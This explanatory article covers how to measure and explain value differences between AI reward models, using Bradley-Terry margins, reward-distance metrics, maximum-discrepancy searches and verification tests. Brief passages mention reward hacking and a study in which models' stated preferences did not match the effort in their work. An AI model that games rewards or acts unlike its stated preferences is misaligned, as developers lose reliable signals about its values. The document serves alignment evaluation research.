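# Finding and explaining value differences between reward models

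## What does it mean for two preference models to have different values?

A reward model, or preference model, is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number, which is higher for responses that people are likely to prefer. AI developers use these scores to train chat models, so the qualities a reward model scores highly tend to show up in the chat model's behaviour. The scores reflect judgements about what makes one response better than another, such as whether a frank answer is better than a gentle one, or whether refusing a risky request is better than complying with it. Two reward models can rank most responses alike and still differ on such questions. A developer who is choosing between two reward models, or who has retrained one on new data, would want to know where and how the two versions differ.

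### How a reward model learns and what it is for

Training starts from preference pairs, each made up of a prompt, two responses and a label showing which response a person (or sometimes another AI model) preferred. The developer takes a language model that can already follow instructions and adds a small output layer that turns the model's final internal state into a single score.

The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical rule for paired comparisons from 1952, connects scores to labels. The margin is the score of the first response minus the score of the second, and the rule is

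P(first preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−margin)).

A margin of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a margin of 1 gives 0.73 and a margin of 3 gives 0.95. Training adjusts the model to make the labels as probable as possible, by minimising the average of −log P over the pairs, where P is the probability the model gives to the response people chose. If the model scores the chosen response 3 points higher than the other, the loss for that pair is 0.05. If it scores the chosen response 3 points lower, the loss is 3.05. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences. The rule assumes that one number can summarise a preference, that preferences are never circular and that it doesn't matter who the annotator was. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that real data often violate these assumptions.

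The finished reward model then replaces the human judge. The chat model writes responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty that grows as the chat model drifts from its starting point, because the scores are only reliable for text similar to the training pairs. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), OpenAI's InstructGPT used 33,000 prompts to train its reward model and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning. Current recipes have many more stages and rely heavily on tasks, such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer. Developers still use preference scores for tasks that a program can't check, and the last stage of DeepSeek R1's training combines both kinds of reward.

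### Why only margins carry meaning

Adding 5 to the score of every response to a prompt leaves the margins between them unchanged, and therefore the probabilities too, so both sets of scores fit the training comparisons equally well. A score of 7 for a joke and 4 for a piece of medical advice therefore doesn't mean the joke is better, and one model's 7 isn't comparable with another's. *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* (Jiang, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) also notes that the meaning of a score is unclear outside a comparison.

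Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024), in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings and ran them on RewardBench, a standard test set. The models scored responses on a scale from 1 to 20. On reasoning prompts, the variance across the ten models of the score for the better response averaged 4.71, while the variance of the margin between the better and worse responses averaged only 0.09, so nearly all of the apparent disagreement was a harmless offset. On ordinary chat prompts, the figures were 4.22 and 2.37, so the models did differ in how they compared responses.

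The size of a margin matters as well as its sign, at least among models trained with the Bradley-Terry method. For these models, a margin of 1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1 in favor of the higher-scoring response. Some developers instead train reward models to predict ratings from 1 to 5, so the margins are in rating points. It is safer to compare models of different types by which response they score higher than by the size of the margin.

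### An example with candour and warmth

Suppose a reward model's score is a weighted sum of two qualities, candour and warmth. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) uses the same linear form, with more dimensions, to model people's choices. Model A gives candour a weight of 2 and warmth a weight of 1, while Model B gives candour 1 and warmth 2. A user asks for an opinion on a first short story, and each model compares two replies.

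| First reply minus second | Margin, A | Margin, B | P(first), A | P(first), B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 candour, +1 warmth | 2 + 1 = 3 | 1 + 2 = 3 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| +1 candour, −1 warmth | 2 − 1 = +1 | 1 − 2 = −1 | 0.73 | 0.27 |

In the first row, one reply is both franker and kinder than the other, and the two models give it the same margin. In the second row, the franker reply is colder, and the models prefer different replies. We call such a pair a discriminating case. Both models reward candour and warmth, but they differ in which they put first, and this shows only when the two qualities conflict. A's margin minus B's equals the difference in candour minus the difference in warmth, which is zero when those differences are equal.

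But a single discriminating case isn't enough to determine the weights. A's margin of +1 in the second row fits weights of 2 and 1, but also 5 and 4, or 1 and 0. The first row shows that the weights sum to 3, so they must be 2 and 1. With two dimensions, two well-chosen pairs are enough. Real responses differ in length, tone, layout, content and potentially thousands of other features, as Wojtowicz and colleagues point out, and a choice between two responses doesn't show which differences mattered. They give the example of a student who picks Brown over Penn State. People assume that Brown's small classes mattered and its place in the alphabet didn't, but a standard Bradley-Terry model doesn't include that background knowledge.

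### Four reasons for a differing verdict

Two models may disagree about a pair because they have different weights. There are three other possible explanations, and they require different responses from whoever is comparing the models.

**Values.** Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, analysed several public sets of preference pairs. In one of them, HH-RLHF, a response that went along with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing won 14 percentage points less often. In LMArena, where members of the public vote between chat models, a response that refused the user's request won 31 points less often. Both figures hold response length constant. The two groups of annotators could presumably all recognise a refusal when they saw one; they ranked it differently. (The prompts differ between the datasets too, so some of the gap may come from what people were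 asking for.)

Two models with the same values can prefer different responses because they hold different beliefs. They may give accuracy the same weight but disagree about which response is accurate. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) asked seven chat models which of two isotopes has the longer half-life, using the same forced-choice format as for moral dilemmas. Models that answer the isotope question differently disagree about a fact, whatever their values. Beliefs can also change the answer to a question that seems to be only about values. Suppose two models both value a policy's success at 10, its failure at 0 and a safe alternative at 5. If one model thinks the policy has a 60 percent chance of success, it values the policy at 6 and picks it. If the other thinks the chance is 30 percent, it values the policy at 3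 and picks the safe alternative. Models may also choose different responses because they disagree about what the user meant. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined a dataset in which a user writes "Pretend you are a postgresql server". One response describes itself as a robust database, while the other prints a command prompt and waits for input.

**Competence.** Sometimes a judge has all the information needed for the right verdict but fails to reason from it correctly. The same study cites a question about finding a generator for a group of integers, which one response wrongly answers with the Sieve of Eratosthenes, a method for listing prime numbers. A judge who can't follow the mathematics may well reward that response for its fluent explanation. Human labels pass this weakness on to the models trained on them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that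 a labeller may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong.

Some disagreement is **noise**, as when an annotator loses concentration or the guidelines are unclear. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) uses "noise" only for this kind of variation and treats disagreement rooted in personal beliefs and experience as signal. Some labels may express no real preference, as *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues. In models, noise usually comes from the random seed used in training and the order of the options. A model that always picks the first response will reverse its choice when the order is swapped. Noise is especially likely to flip the choice on pairs with a margin near zero, since a margin of 0.1 corresponds to a probability of only 0.52.

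Each of these causes can be tested for or controlled. Repeating a comparison in both orders exposes noise, and stating the disputed fact in the prompt should remove a difference in belief. Using only questions without a single right answer limits the effect of competence, which is why Movva and colleagues drop mathematics and coding prompts from their data. If a disagreement remains after these steps and follows a pattern across many pairs, it is a good candidate for a value difference. A consistent preference for short answers counts as a value here, although few people would call it a moral stance.

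Such tastes make up much of the disagreement among human annotators. Zhang and colleagues found diverging preferences in 39 percent of the pairs in one dataset and 24 percent in another. They then categorized the causes in samples of these pairs, allowing several per pair. Verbosity contributed to 38 and 44 percent of the divergent cases, and errors to 14 and 24 percent. The categories take some judgment to apply, and the three researchers who labelled the pairs reached moderate agreement (a kappa of about 0.6, where 1 is perfect). Still, mistakes alone do not account for the disagreement.

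### What can be compared

We can compare any two sources of pairwise preferences. To compare two reward models, we run both on the same pairs. To compare two groups of annotators, we fit a model to each group's labels and compare the fits. We can similarly compare a person with a model. Wojtowicz and colleagues estimate a person's weights on named dimensions from that person's choices, which expresses the person's preferences in the same terms as the model's.

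Chat models produce text and not scores, but there are two ways to recover an implicit preference model from one. The first uses its probabilities. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the training objective described above, reward minus a penalty for drift, and solved it for the reward. If π is the trained model, π₀ the model it started from and β the strength of the penalty, then

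reward(prompt, response) = β log [π(response | prompt) / π₀(response | prompt)] + a term that depends only on the prompt.

The last term is hard to calculate, but it is the same for both responses, so it cancels out of the margin. The margin then compares how much training raised the probability of each response. If β = 1 and training made the frank reply to the short-story writer 4 times as likely as before and the kind reply 1.5 times as likely, the margin is log(4/1.5), or 0.98, close to model A's. This method requires probabilities from both the trained model and its starting point, which companies with closed models seldom provide.

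The second way is to ask the models to choose between outcomes. *Utility Engineering*, by Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, showed chat models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500 and made them choose, ten times in each order. It then fitted a score to every outcome, using a model closely related to Bradley-Terry. For GPT-4o, the scores correctly predicted 92 percent of held-out choices. *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems for multi-criteria decision-making* (2026), a study of hospital management, does something similar on a small scale. A language model chooses between ways of running an emergency department, each described by two outcomes, and the ratio of the two fitted coefficients gives the outcomes' relative weight. The ratio of candour to warmth would be 2 for model A and one half for model B.

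One set of scores may not be able to represent a chat model. In the moral dilemmas that Chawla and colleagues used, the model chooses whom a runaway car will hit. GPT-OSS 20B chose the male athlete over the male executive and the executive over the old woman, but strongly chose the old woman over the athlete. Such circular preferences were too large and too frequent to be noise around a single ranking, even with the wording and order held fixed, and a mixture of several rankings often predicted the choices better. Multiple rankings don't necessarily mean that a model has several value systems, though. The same method found the equivalent of nearly five rankings in OLMo 3 7B's answers about which city has more people, a question with one correct order, and those rankings look more like a sign of uncertain knowledge. Circular preferences may also depend on model size. The models in that study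 were fairly small, and Mazeika and colleagues found that circular preferences became rarer as models grew, falling below 1 percent of sampled triples in the largest.

A good fit to a model's choices is also weak evidence of how it behaves when it isn't choosing between options. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted scores that predicted 94.4 percent of held-out choices across seven models. They then told each model that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its essay, grant abstract, incident report or translation won a competition. Judges who could not see the promised outcome preferred the work done for a highly ranked outcome 51.2 percent of the time, indistinguishable from chance. When the models were simply urged to try hard, their work won 76.8 percent of the time, so the judges could recognise better work. The implicit preference model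 is best read as a summary of a chat model's choices that does not establish its motives. It is also different from the reward model used in training, which only partly influences the chat model.

### Why accuracy is not enough

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of held-out pairs on which it scores the human-preferred response higher. Suppose a test has 100 pairs. In 90 of them, the preferred response is both franker and warmer. In the other 10, one response is franker and the other is warmer, and annotators prefer the franker one in 5 pairs and the warmer one in 5. Models A and B both get the first 90 right, but on the other 10, A always picks the franker response and B always picks the warmer one. Each gets 5 of those right, so both have 95 percent accuracy despite disagreeing on all 10.

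In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained sets of 25 reward models that differed only in their random seeds. On a dialogue task, the largest models averaged 69.2 percent accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. Yet when two models from different pretraining runs each had to choose the best of 16 responses, they chose different ones more than half the time. This shows that models with almost equal accuracy can disagree often, but it doesn't establish that their values differ, because many of those choices may have been near-ties.

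Comparing values therefore involves two tasks beyond measuring accuracy. The first is to find pairs of responses that the two models rank differently, either by searching existing pairs or by writing new ones. An accuracy score does not identify these pairs, and neither does a distance between reward functions, which reduces the whole disagreement to one number. The second task is to explain the disagreements with a general statement, such as "A gives candour priority over warmth", that a reader can understand and test on pairs neither model has scored yet.

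The second task needs a vocabulary, and one common source is the sparse autoencoder. Language models represent a text as a long list of numbers, and a reader can rarely interpret any single number. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that converts the list into features and is trained to rebuild the list from them, with only a few features active at a time. This limit tends to make each feature represent something that recurs across many texts. Movva and colleagues feed theirs the difference between the representations of two responses, so that the features describe how the responses differ. They allow 32 features per dataset, of which about four are active for a typical pair. Ideally, the frank and the kind reply to the short-story writer would activate one feature for candour and another for warmth. The network doesn't name the features, so a person or a language model has to look at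 the pairs on which a feature is most active and guess what they have in common. The guess can then be checked against pairs that weren't used to make it.

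## How are cases found on which two reward models disagree?

Finding responses on which two reward models disagree requires a search, and the results depend on the search criteria. The quickest way to compare the models is to compute a single number for how far apart they are, but this doesn't identify those responses. Researchers in reinforcement learning have studied how to compute such a number since 2020, and their work shows which differences between two sets of scores matter.

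### Measuring the distance between two reward functions

Subtracting one model's scores from the other's is a misleading way to find disagreements. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC* that multiplying a reward function by a large positive number can move it arbitrarily far from the original without changing any preference. Conversely, a function with tiny values is very close to its own negative, which has the opposite preferences.

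Another option is to train an agent on each reward function and compare what the agents do. This takes a lot of computation and can miss a difference. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, give the example of an agent that can reach three states. The learned reward ranks the user's favourite state first but puts the other two in the wrong order. The agent goes to the favourite state until that state becomes unreachable, and then it goes to the one the user likes least.

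Their alternative, Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), compares the functions directly. They designed it for agents that act over many steps, where a reward function R gives a number to each transition from a state s, through an action a, to a next state s′. EPIC first removes what the field calls shaping, meaning extra reward of the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). Here Φ gives each state a value, and γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. An example is a bonus that a robot earns for approaching its goal and loses for moving away. Over a long path these bonuses cancel, apart from a term that depends only on the starting state, so they don't change which behaviour is best. To remove them, EPIC replaces R with

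C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

where E is an average and the capitals S, A and S′ inside it are randomly drawn states and actions. Shaping raises some terms by exactly as much as it lowers others, so two functions that differ only in shaping get the same C. The next step is to compute the correlation ρ between the two versions of C over a chosen set of transitions, which removes differences of scale. The EPIC distance is then

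√((1 − ρ) / 2),

also called the Pearson distance. It is 0 for equivalent functions, 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposites.

Suppose an agent optimises one reward function and we judge it by another. Its regret is the reward it loses compared with the best possible agent. Gleave and colleagues proved that this regret is at most a constant times the EPIC distance between the two functions, so a small distance limits the regret. But the constant grows when the optimised agent makes transitions that the chosen set rarely contains. This is a serious limitation for reward models, because reinforcement learning pushes a chat model towards high-scoring responses that may be rare in any test set.

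Two reward functions can be far apart without any regret, for instance in an environment where actions have no effect. Skalse and colleagues address this by measuring distance within a fixed environment. Their STARC metrics (for "standardised reward comparison") also ignore differences that average out over the possible next states, and they bound worst-case regret from above and below. A STARC distance of zero means that the two functions rank all ways of behaving in the same order, and any other measure with both bounds must equal a STARC metric up to constant factors. In a test on 49,152 pairs of random reward functions in small artificial environments, a STARC metric had a correlation of 0.856 with regret, compared with 0.778 for EPIC. DARD, a variant of EPIC that takes account of where actions lead, reached 0.782, almost level with EPIC, although the survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement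 Learning* (2025) describes it as more predictive.

STARC distances can be hard to estimate from samples. In a simulated robot-arm task, Skalse and colleagues compared a reward function with a copy that differed only in shaping, and estimated a distance of 0.90 when the true distance was 0. They estimated 1.71 for the function's exact negative, so the two estimates were in the right order but inaccurate.

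*Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025) deals with missing data. Its example is a ten-by-ten grid, which has at least 10,000 conceivable transitions, although an agent that moves one square at a time can make fewer than 400 of them. EPIC also averages over rewards for the transitions the agent can't make, and these rewards may be unknown or undefined. The paper's Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance adds averaging terms to address this. In tests ranging from grids to the video game StarCraft II, it identified which reward functions came from the same agent more accurately than earlier measures did. Nyanhongo and colleagues also object that STARC depends on value functions, which can take about as much computation as training an agent, something direct comparison was supposed to avoid.

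### Distance between reward models that score single responses

Most of this machinery is unnecessary when a reward model scores one response to one prompt. The prompt is the state, the response is the action, and we can treat every response as leading to the same final state. Φ(s′) is then the same for all responses, so shaping adds only a term that depends on the prompt. Two reward models are therefore equivalent in EPIC's sense if one equals the other multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant for each prompt. Subtracting the average score for each prompt removes the shaping. The correlation between the resulting scores is the same as the correlation between the two models' margins on randomly drawn pairs of responses to the same prompt. Missing transitions also matter less because a developer can always generate more responses, but the distance still describes only the kinds of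 response in the sample.

(Scale isn't completely harmless in practice. When training includes a penalty for drift, doubling every score has the same effect as halving the penalty, so the chat model moves further from its starting point. EPIC treats the two reward models as identical.)

In the short-story example, model A gives candour a weight of 2 and warmth a weight of 1, and model B does the reverse. Suppose that the differences in candour and warmth between two responses are independent and follow bell curves with the same variance, which we set to 1. The variance of each model's margin is then 2² + 1² = 5, and the covariance between the margins is 2×1 + 1×2 = 4. The correlation is 4/5 = 0.8 and the distance is √0.1, or about 0.32. For bell curves, the two margins have opposite signs on a share arccos(0.8)/π of pairs, so the models disagree on about 20 percent of pairs despite their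 high correlation.

The distance also doesn't always follow the amount of disagreement, because it depends on how the scores are spaced as well as how they rank the responses. Suppose a Model C returns the cube of A's score. Cubing preserves order, so C and A prefer the same response in every pair. But if A's scores for each prompt follow a bell curve centred on zero, the correlation between A and C is 0.77 and their distance is 0.34, slightly more than the distance between A and B.

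Distances are still useful for an overview. Gleave and colleagues suggest using them to group reward models trained with different methods, and *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) cites EPIC distances as further evidence that language models mostly adjust the coefficients when they repeatedly revise a reward function written in code. But a distance of 0.32 could come from a disagreement about candour, refusals or bullet points, and it doesn't show which pairs make up the 20 percent.

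### Searching for contradictions

The idea of testing two models on cases where they disagree comes from vision research. Wang and Simoncelli (2008), in *Maximum differentiation (MAD) competition*, compared two formulas that predict how good a distorted image looks to people. Their program altered a distorted image to make two versions, one with the best possible score from one formula and one with the worst, while keeping the other formula's score fixed. People then compared the two versions. If one looked clearly better, the formula that rated them equal was wrong. The researchers then repeated the test with the formulas' roles swapped.

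Wang and Simoncelli tested mean squared error, which averages the squared differences between pixels, against a newer index of structural similarity. Five viewers judged 200 pairs of images. At medium and high levels of distortion, the viewers could easily rank images that mean squared error scored as equal, which was evidence against it. When the structural index scored heavily distorted images as equal, the viewers disagreed about which was better. Wang and Simoncelli stress that such a test can refute one model without showing that the other is right.

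For models A and B, the corresponding pair has a first reply that is 1 unit franker and 2 units colder than the second. A's margin is 2 − 2 = 0 and B's is 1 − 4 = −3. If readers clearly prefer one of the replies, A's equal scores are a mistake by their standards.

Later versions select cases from a pool instead of synthesising them. *Group MAD Competition*, by Ma and colleagues, used 94,880 distorted images to compare 16 quality formulas. In *I Am Going MAD*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020) compared 11 image classifiers using a large pool of unlabelled photographs. Human labels cost much more than running a classifier, so they ran every classifier on the whole pool and asked people to label only the images with the strongest disagreement. The number of labels needed depends on the number of classifiers and the number of images per comparison, not on the size of the pool. They also weighted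 disagreements by meaning, so confusing a chihuahua with another breed of dog counts less than confusing it with a watermelon.

When two classifiers disagree about a photograph, one may be right, both may be wrong, or both may be right because the photograph contains two objects, such as guacamole and a mortar. The last case complicates ranking classifiers, so Wang and colleagues suggest using photographs with a single main object. But that case is the interesting one when comparing the values of reward models, since two models may likewise respond to different real merits of two replies.

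Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020), in *Controversial Stimuli*, made the logic of these tests explicit. They generated images that one neural network confidently classified as, say, a 7 and another as a 3. Human answers can't agree with both networks, so each image provides evidence against at least one of them, and nobody has to know the right answer in advance. Their search starts from random noise and maximises the smallest of several confidence values, so an image scores well only if both networks are confident and contradict each other. Many of the images didn't look like any digit to people, which was evidence against both networks.

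When two reward models prefer different responses in a pair, a person who has to choose will agree with exactly one of the models, but different people may agree with different models. If half of the readers want the frank reply and half want the kind one, each model agrees with half of the readers, and the contradiction only proves that neither model agrees with everyone. People may also consider the two responses equally good. *Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) argues that reward models are oversensitive, meaning they can be good at telling good responses from bad ones and still fail to recognise equally good responses as equal. Two models can then rank equally good responses differently without having different values.

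The closest forerunner for text is *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments* (Golan, Siegelman and colleagues, 2022). The researchers asked 100 people which of two sentences they would be more likely to encounter, and compared the answers with the probabilities from nine language models. On randomly paired sentences from Reddit, the models tended to give the higher probability to the same sentence, and they did not differ significantly in how well they predicted people's choices. When the researchers selected pairs on which two models disagreed, many differences became significant.

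Replacing words in real sentences to make the models disagree separated them even more, but it made the sentences strange. "Luke has a ton of experience with winning" became "Nothing has a world of excitement and joys". People consistently preferred the originals, even where a strong language model assigned the altered version at least as high a probability. Synthetic cases can therefore expose differences that ordinary text would never reveal, but some of these may hardly matter for ordinary text. Selecting from realistic responses avoids that problem but can find only the disagreements that the pool contains.

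A search for strong disagreement also tends to pick up noise, including differences that come only from the random seed. Golan, Guo and colleagues (2022) guarded against this in *Distinguishing representational geometries with controversial stimuli*, which searched for faces that would distinguish six neural networks. They trained each network more than once and favoured sets of faces for which a network's retrained copy predicted its output better than any rival network did. The optimised set singled out one network as the best model of human judgments, whereas random faces and faces chosen by a systematic scheme failed to identify a best model. The same check would work for reward models. Running the search on two seeds of the same model would show whether it finds disagreements as strong as those between different models.

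### The Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competition

*Sample-Efficient Human Evaluation of Large Language Models via Maximum Discrepancy Competition* (2024) brought the approach to chat models and compared eight of them. Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, then applied it to reward models. Their method, PMDC for short, rescales each model's scores so that its lowest score in the dataset becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1. For two models A and B, it then looks for the prompt and pair of responses with the largest value of

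| (A's margin) − (B's margin) |,

where the margins use the rescaled scores.

The prompts came from six existing test sets, which cover general knowledge, school mathematics, programming, common sense, truthfulness and open-ended instructions. A language model rewrote them to make them harder and more varied, and to reduce the chance that a reward model had seen them in training. Each experiment used 1,000 randomly drawn prompts and five responses to each from a pool of 20 language models. Ten reward models scored every response. The method selects the ten cases with the largest gaps for each of the 45 pairs of reward models, which gives 450 cases to judge, whereas judging every pair of responses would take 10,000 comparisons. Claude Sonnet 4 then chose the better response in each case. A reward model wins against its opponent when it agrees with Claude and the opponent doesn't, and a Bradley-Terry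 model turns the wins into a ranking.

The best reward model, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, agreed with Claude in 91.6 percent of its cases. The next two reached 74.8 and 65.3 percent, and the last, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, reached 24.9 percent. The ranking differed substantially from the one on RewardBench 2, a standard test set with fixed pairs, where some models, including the last-placed one, did much better. Luo and colleagues conclude that fixed benchmarks may overestimate how robust such models are.

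The ranking is fairly stable. Across five runs with new prompts and responses, most models kept the same or neighbouring positions, while results varied much more with randomly chosen pairs. Five cases per pair of models produced almost the same order as a hundred.

The agreement rates are relative, though. If the two models contradict each other in every selected case, Claude must agree with exactly one of them, so the average rate across all models must be 50 percent, however good or bad they are. The ten published rates average 49.9 percent. A rate of 24.9 percent therefore means that when the model disagreed with one of the other nine, Claude usually agreed with the other one. It doesn't mean that the model is wrong on three out of four ordinary pairs. Golan, Guo and colleagues make the same point about their results on faces, and recommend using such results to compare models rather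 than as an absolute benchmark.

### A large gap is not always a contradiction

The PMDC objective selects for a large gap between the two reward models' margins, which is not quite the same as a disagreement. Two pairs of replies to the short-story writer illustrate the difference.

| First reply minus second | Margin, A | Margin, B | Gap | Same preference? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2 candour, −0.5 warmth | 3.5 | 1 | 2.5 | Yes |
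| +1 candour, −1 warmth | 1 | −1 | 2 | No |

The search would choose the first pair, although both models prefer the franker reply there and differ only in how strongly. Suppose A and B score 10,000 independent pairs, with the same bell curves as before, and we keep the ten with the largest gaps. On average, the models would agree on which reply is better in two or three of those ten. In PMDC's scoring procedure, such a pair can't produce a win for either side, so it uses up a judgment without changing the ranking.

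One fix is to use the minimum, as in *Controversial Stimuli*. If we score each pair by the smaller of A's margin and B's margin with the sign reversed, the first pair gets min(3.5, −1) = −1 and the second gets min(1, 1) = 1. A pair gets a positive score only if the models prefer different responses, and a high score only if both preferences are strong. Scoring each pair in both orders catches the cases where B prefers the first response. The gap can still be useful, because when one model gives a pair a huge margin and the other a tiny one, the pair may reveal a value that only one of them holds, even if something else makes both prefer the same response.

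Rescaling can distort the gaps too. Suppose the scores of A and B both run from −10 to 10, and A gives a single garbled response a score of −30. A's range grows from 20 to 40, which halves its rescaled margins. On the pair in which one reply is a unit franker and a unit warmer, both models have a margin of 3, which rescales to 0.075 for A and 0.15 for B, a gap of 0.075. On the pair where the models contradict each other, the rescaled margins are 0.025 and −0.05, also a gap of 0.075. Because of one bad response, the gap no longer distinguishes perfect agreement from a contradiction. Dividing by the standard deviation of each model's margins is less sensitive to outliers. If both models use the Bradley-Terry rule, their margins are already in the same units, so it may be better to leave them alone or to correct only for overconfidence. None of these choices affects which response each model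 prefers, which is another reason to look at contradictions first.

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) describes a plan for choosing training prompts on which several judges disagree, with two precautions. The data used to put scores on a common scale should be separate from the data used to select prompts, to train or to evaluate. The plan also includes a comparison group matched for length, because prompts with high disagreement may simply be the ones that attract long answers. Without this group, a researcher could infer a value difference from cases that mainly have length in common.

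The pool of candidate cases matters as much as the objective used to select from it. Most of the test sets that PMDC draws on consist of questions with right answers, so many of the disagreements it finds may be about competence rather than values. For single-token responses, the pool can be complete because a program can score every token in a model's vocabulary. Language models can also write scenarios for conflicts that existing prompts don't cover. Whatever the pool, the cases are selected to be extreme, so a researcher also needs a random sample to find out how often two models disagree.

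### The judge has values too

PMDC treats the judge's choice as the right answer. This makes sense if one response is mistaken. But if the responses differ in something like candour, the judge's choice reflects a third set of values, and PMDC counts a reward model's disagreement with the judge as an error.

Suppose a judge gives candour a weight of 1.5 and warmth a weight of 1, which puts it between A and B but closer to A. Under the same bell curves, the judge agrees with A on 96 percent of all pairs and with B on 83 percent. On the pairs where A and B disagree, it agrees with A 81 percent of the time and with B 19 percent. If the judge's weights were reversed, these figures would swap, even though neither reward model had changed. A fairly small difference in values can therefore make one model look good and the other look broken.

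Luo and colleagues gave Claude instructions that list seven qualities: accuracy, relevance, clarity, conciseness, depth, logic and practicality. Some of these conflict, and the researchers asked only for "the best balance between information content and readability". Claude had to pick one response and could not declare a tie.

In one case published by Luo and colleagues, the prompt is a question about what will happen if one lemming jumps off a cliff. Both responses explain that the lemming may or may not survive and that the story of mass suicide is a myth. A Skywork model preferred the shorter response, while Claude preferred the more comprehensive one. Luo and colleagues list the case as an example of length bias, in which a model prefers short answers when the question needs a deeper explanation. Whether this question needs one is a matter of taste, and a reader in a hurry might prefer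 the shorter response.

Claude's choices on 200 of the selected pairs matched the majority vote of three language-processing researchers 94.5 percent of the time, and the choices of two other language models 95 and 96 percent of the time. So the ranking isn't due to a quirk of Claude's. But this check can't show that other people would agree, and a majority vote doesn't show whether the three researchers disagreed on any pairs.

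The question matters in practice when developers train on the judge's choices. Luo and colleagues fine-tuned a reward model on 4,500 such pairs, and its overall score on RewardBench 2 rose from 0.568 to 0.599. The gains were largest on prompts with several equally good answers (7.1 points) and on mathematics (4.5 points), while the score for staying on topic fell by 5.4 points and the score for safety by 1.6. They attributed the losses to the small size and narrow coverage of the training data. Such fine-tuning moves a reward model towards the judge, which corrects the model's mistakes but also removes any values the judge doesn't share. A researcher who only wants to describe how two models differ can study the selected pairs without a judge.

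### A short test for any model

PMDC has to select new cases for every pair of models, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021) looked for a single short test that a person could give to any agent, which they compare to a driving test. The test is meant to verify that the agent's values lead to behaviour the person would approve of, without working out exactly what those values are.

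They assume that the person's reward is a weighted sum of known features. Whenever the person considers option a better than option b, an acceptable agent must have weights w′ that satisfy

w′ · (features of a − features of b) > 0.

Each inequality divides the space of possible weights in two and keeps one side, called a half-space. The weights that satisfy every inequality form a region around the person's own weights. Brown and colleagues proved that if an agent's weights lie in this region, anything optimal under the agent's weights is also optimal under the person's. Many of the inequalities are redundant, so linear programming, a standard technique, is used to find the few that define the region, and these make up the test.

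Suppose the person has Model A's values, with a weight of 2 on candour and 1 on warmth. The test might consist of two questions, each comparing two replies. In the first, one reply has 1 unit more candour and 1 unit less warmth than the other. A prefers it, and any agent that agrees must give candour more weight than warmth. In the second, one reply has 1 unit less candour but 3 units more warmth. A prefers this one too, by −2 + 3 = 1, and any agent that agrees must give candour less than three times the weight of warmth. An agent with weights of 5 and 2 passes both questions. Model B fails the first, and a model with weights of 5 and 1 fails the second. The question an agent fails shows which trade-off it makes differently from A.

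The length of the test depends on what the tester can ask. If the agent can report its weights, one query is enough. If it can report the reward for individual states, the tester needs at most k queries for k features, because k independent equations determine the weights. A reward model provides scores, so k well-chosen margins would be enough. If the agent can only express preferences, a logarithmic number of randomly generated comparisons is enough to describe the region accurately. If the tester can only watch which actions the agent takes, exact verification is impossible.

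Brown and colleagues also proved that a test with just two queries can verify approximate alignment across an infinite family of environments that share the same states and reward function. But the tester has to construct an environment for each query and determine everything the agent would do in it, so each query involves many questions about the agent's behavior.

In a driving simulator with a simulated human, the best tests classified every agent correctly, and one of them needed only six of the 100 questions collected. In a pilot study with preference labels from real people, accuracy was 72 percent.

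The guarantees depend on two main assumptions. The first is that the agent is rational, meaning it always chooses what its reward function ranks highest. A reward model meets this condition because its preferences are defined by its scores, but a chat model with circular preferences doesn't. The second is that the person and the agent share the same features and that both rewards are weighted sums of them. Brown and colleagues say the features can be as complex as needed and can be learned by a neural network whose last layer computes a weighted sum. Reward models usually have such a layer, but each learns its own features, so two models' weights aren't directly comparable. And if a model's reward also depends on something the features leave out, such as the length of a reply, the model can pass every question about candour and warmth and still choose differently from the person when length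 varies.

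## How are scenarios written that set one value against another?

Most existing prompts contain no conflict between values. A recipe request, for example, gives a model no reason to choose between candour and warmth, so two models with opposite priorities may reply equally well. Liu, Ghate and colleagues (2026) note in *Generative Value Conflicts Reveal LLM Priorities* that value conflicts are scarce in alignment datasets.

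Several research groups have language models write scenarios in which no reply can fully serve two values at once. Most of this work tests chat models, which reply in text, so the researchers also need a way to tell which value a reply favours. The same scenarios can test a reward model by having it score two replies that favour different values.

### From pairs of values to user requests

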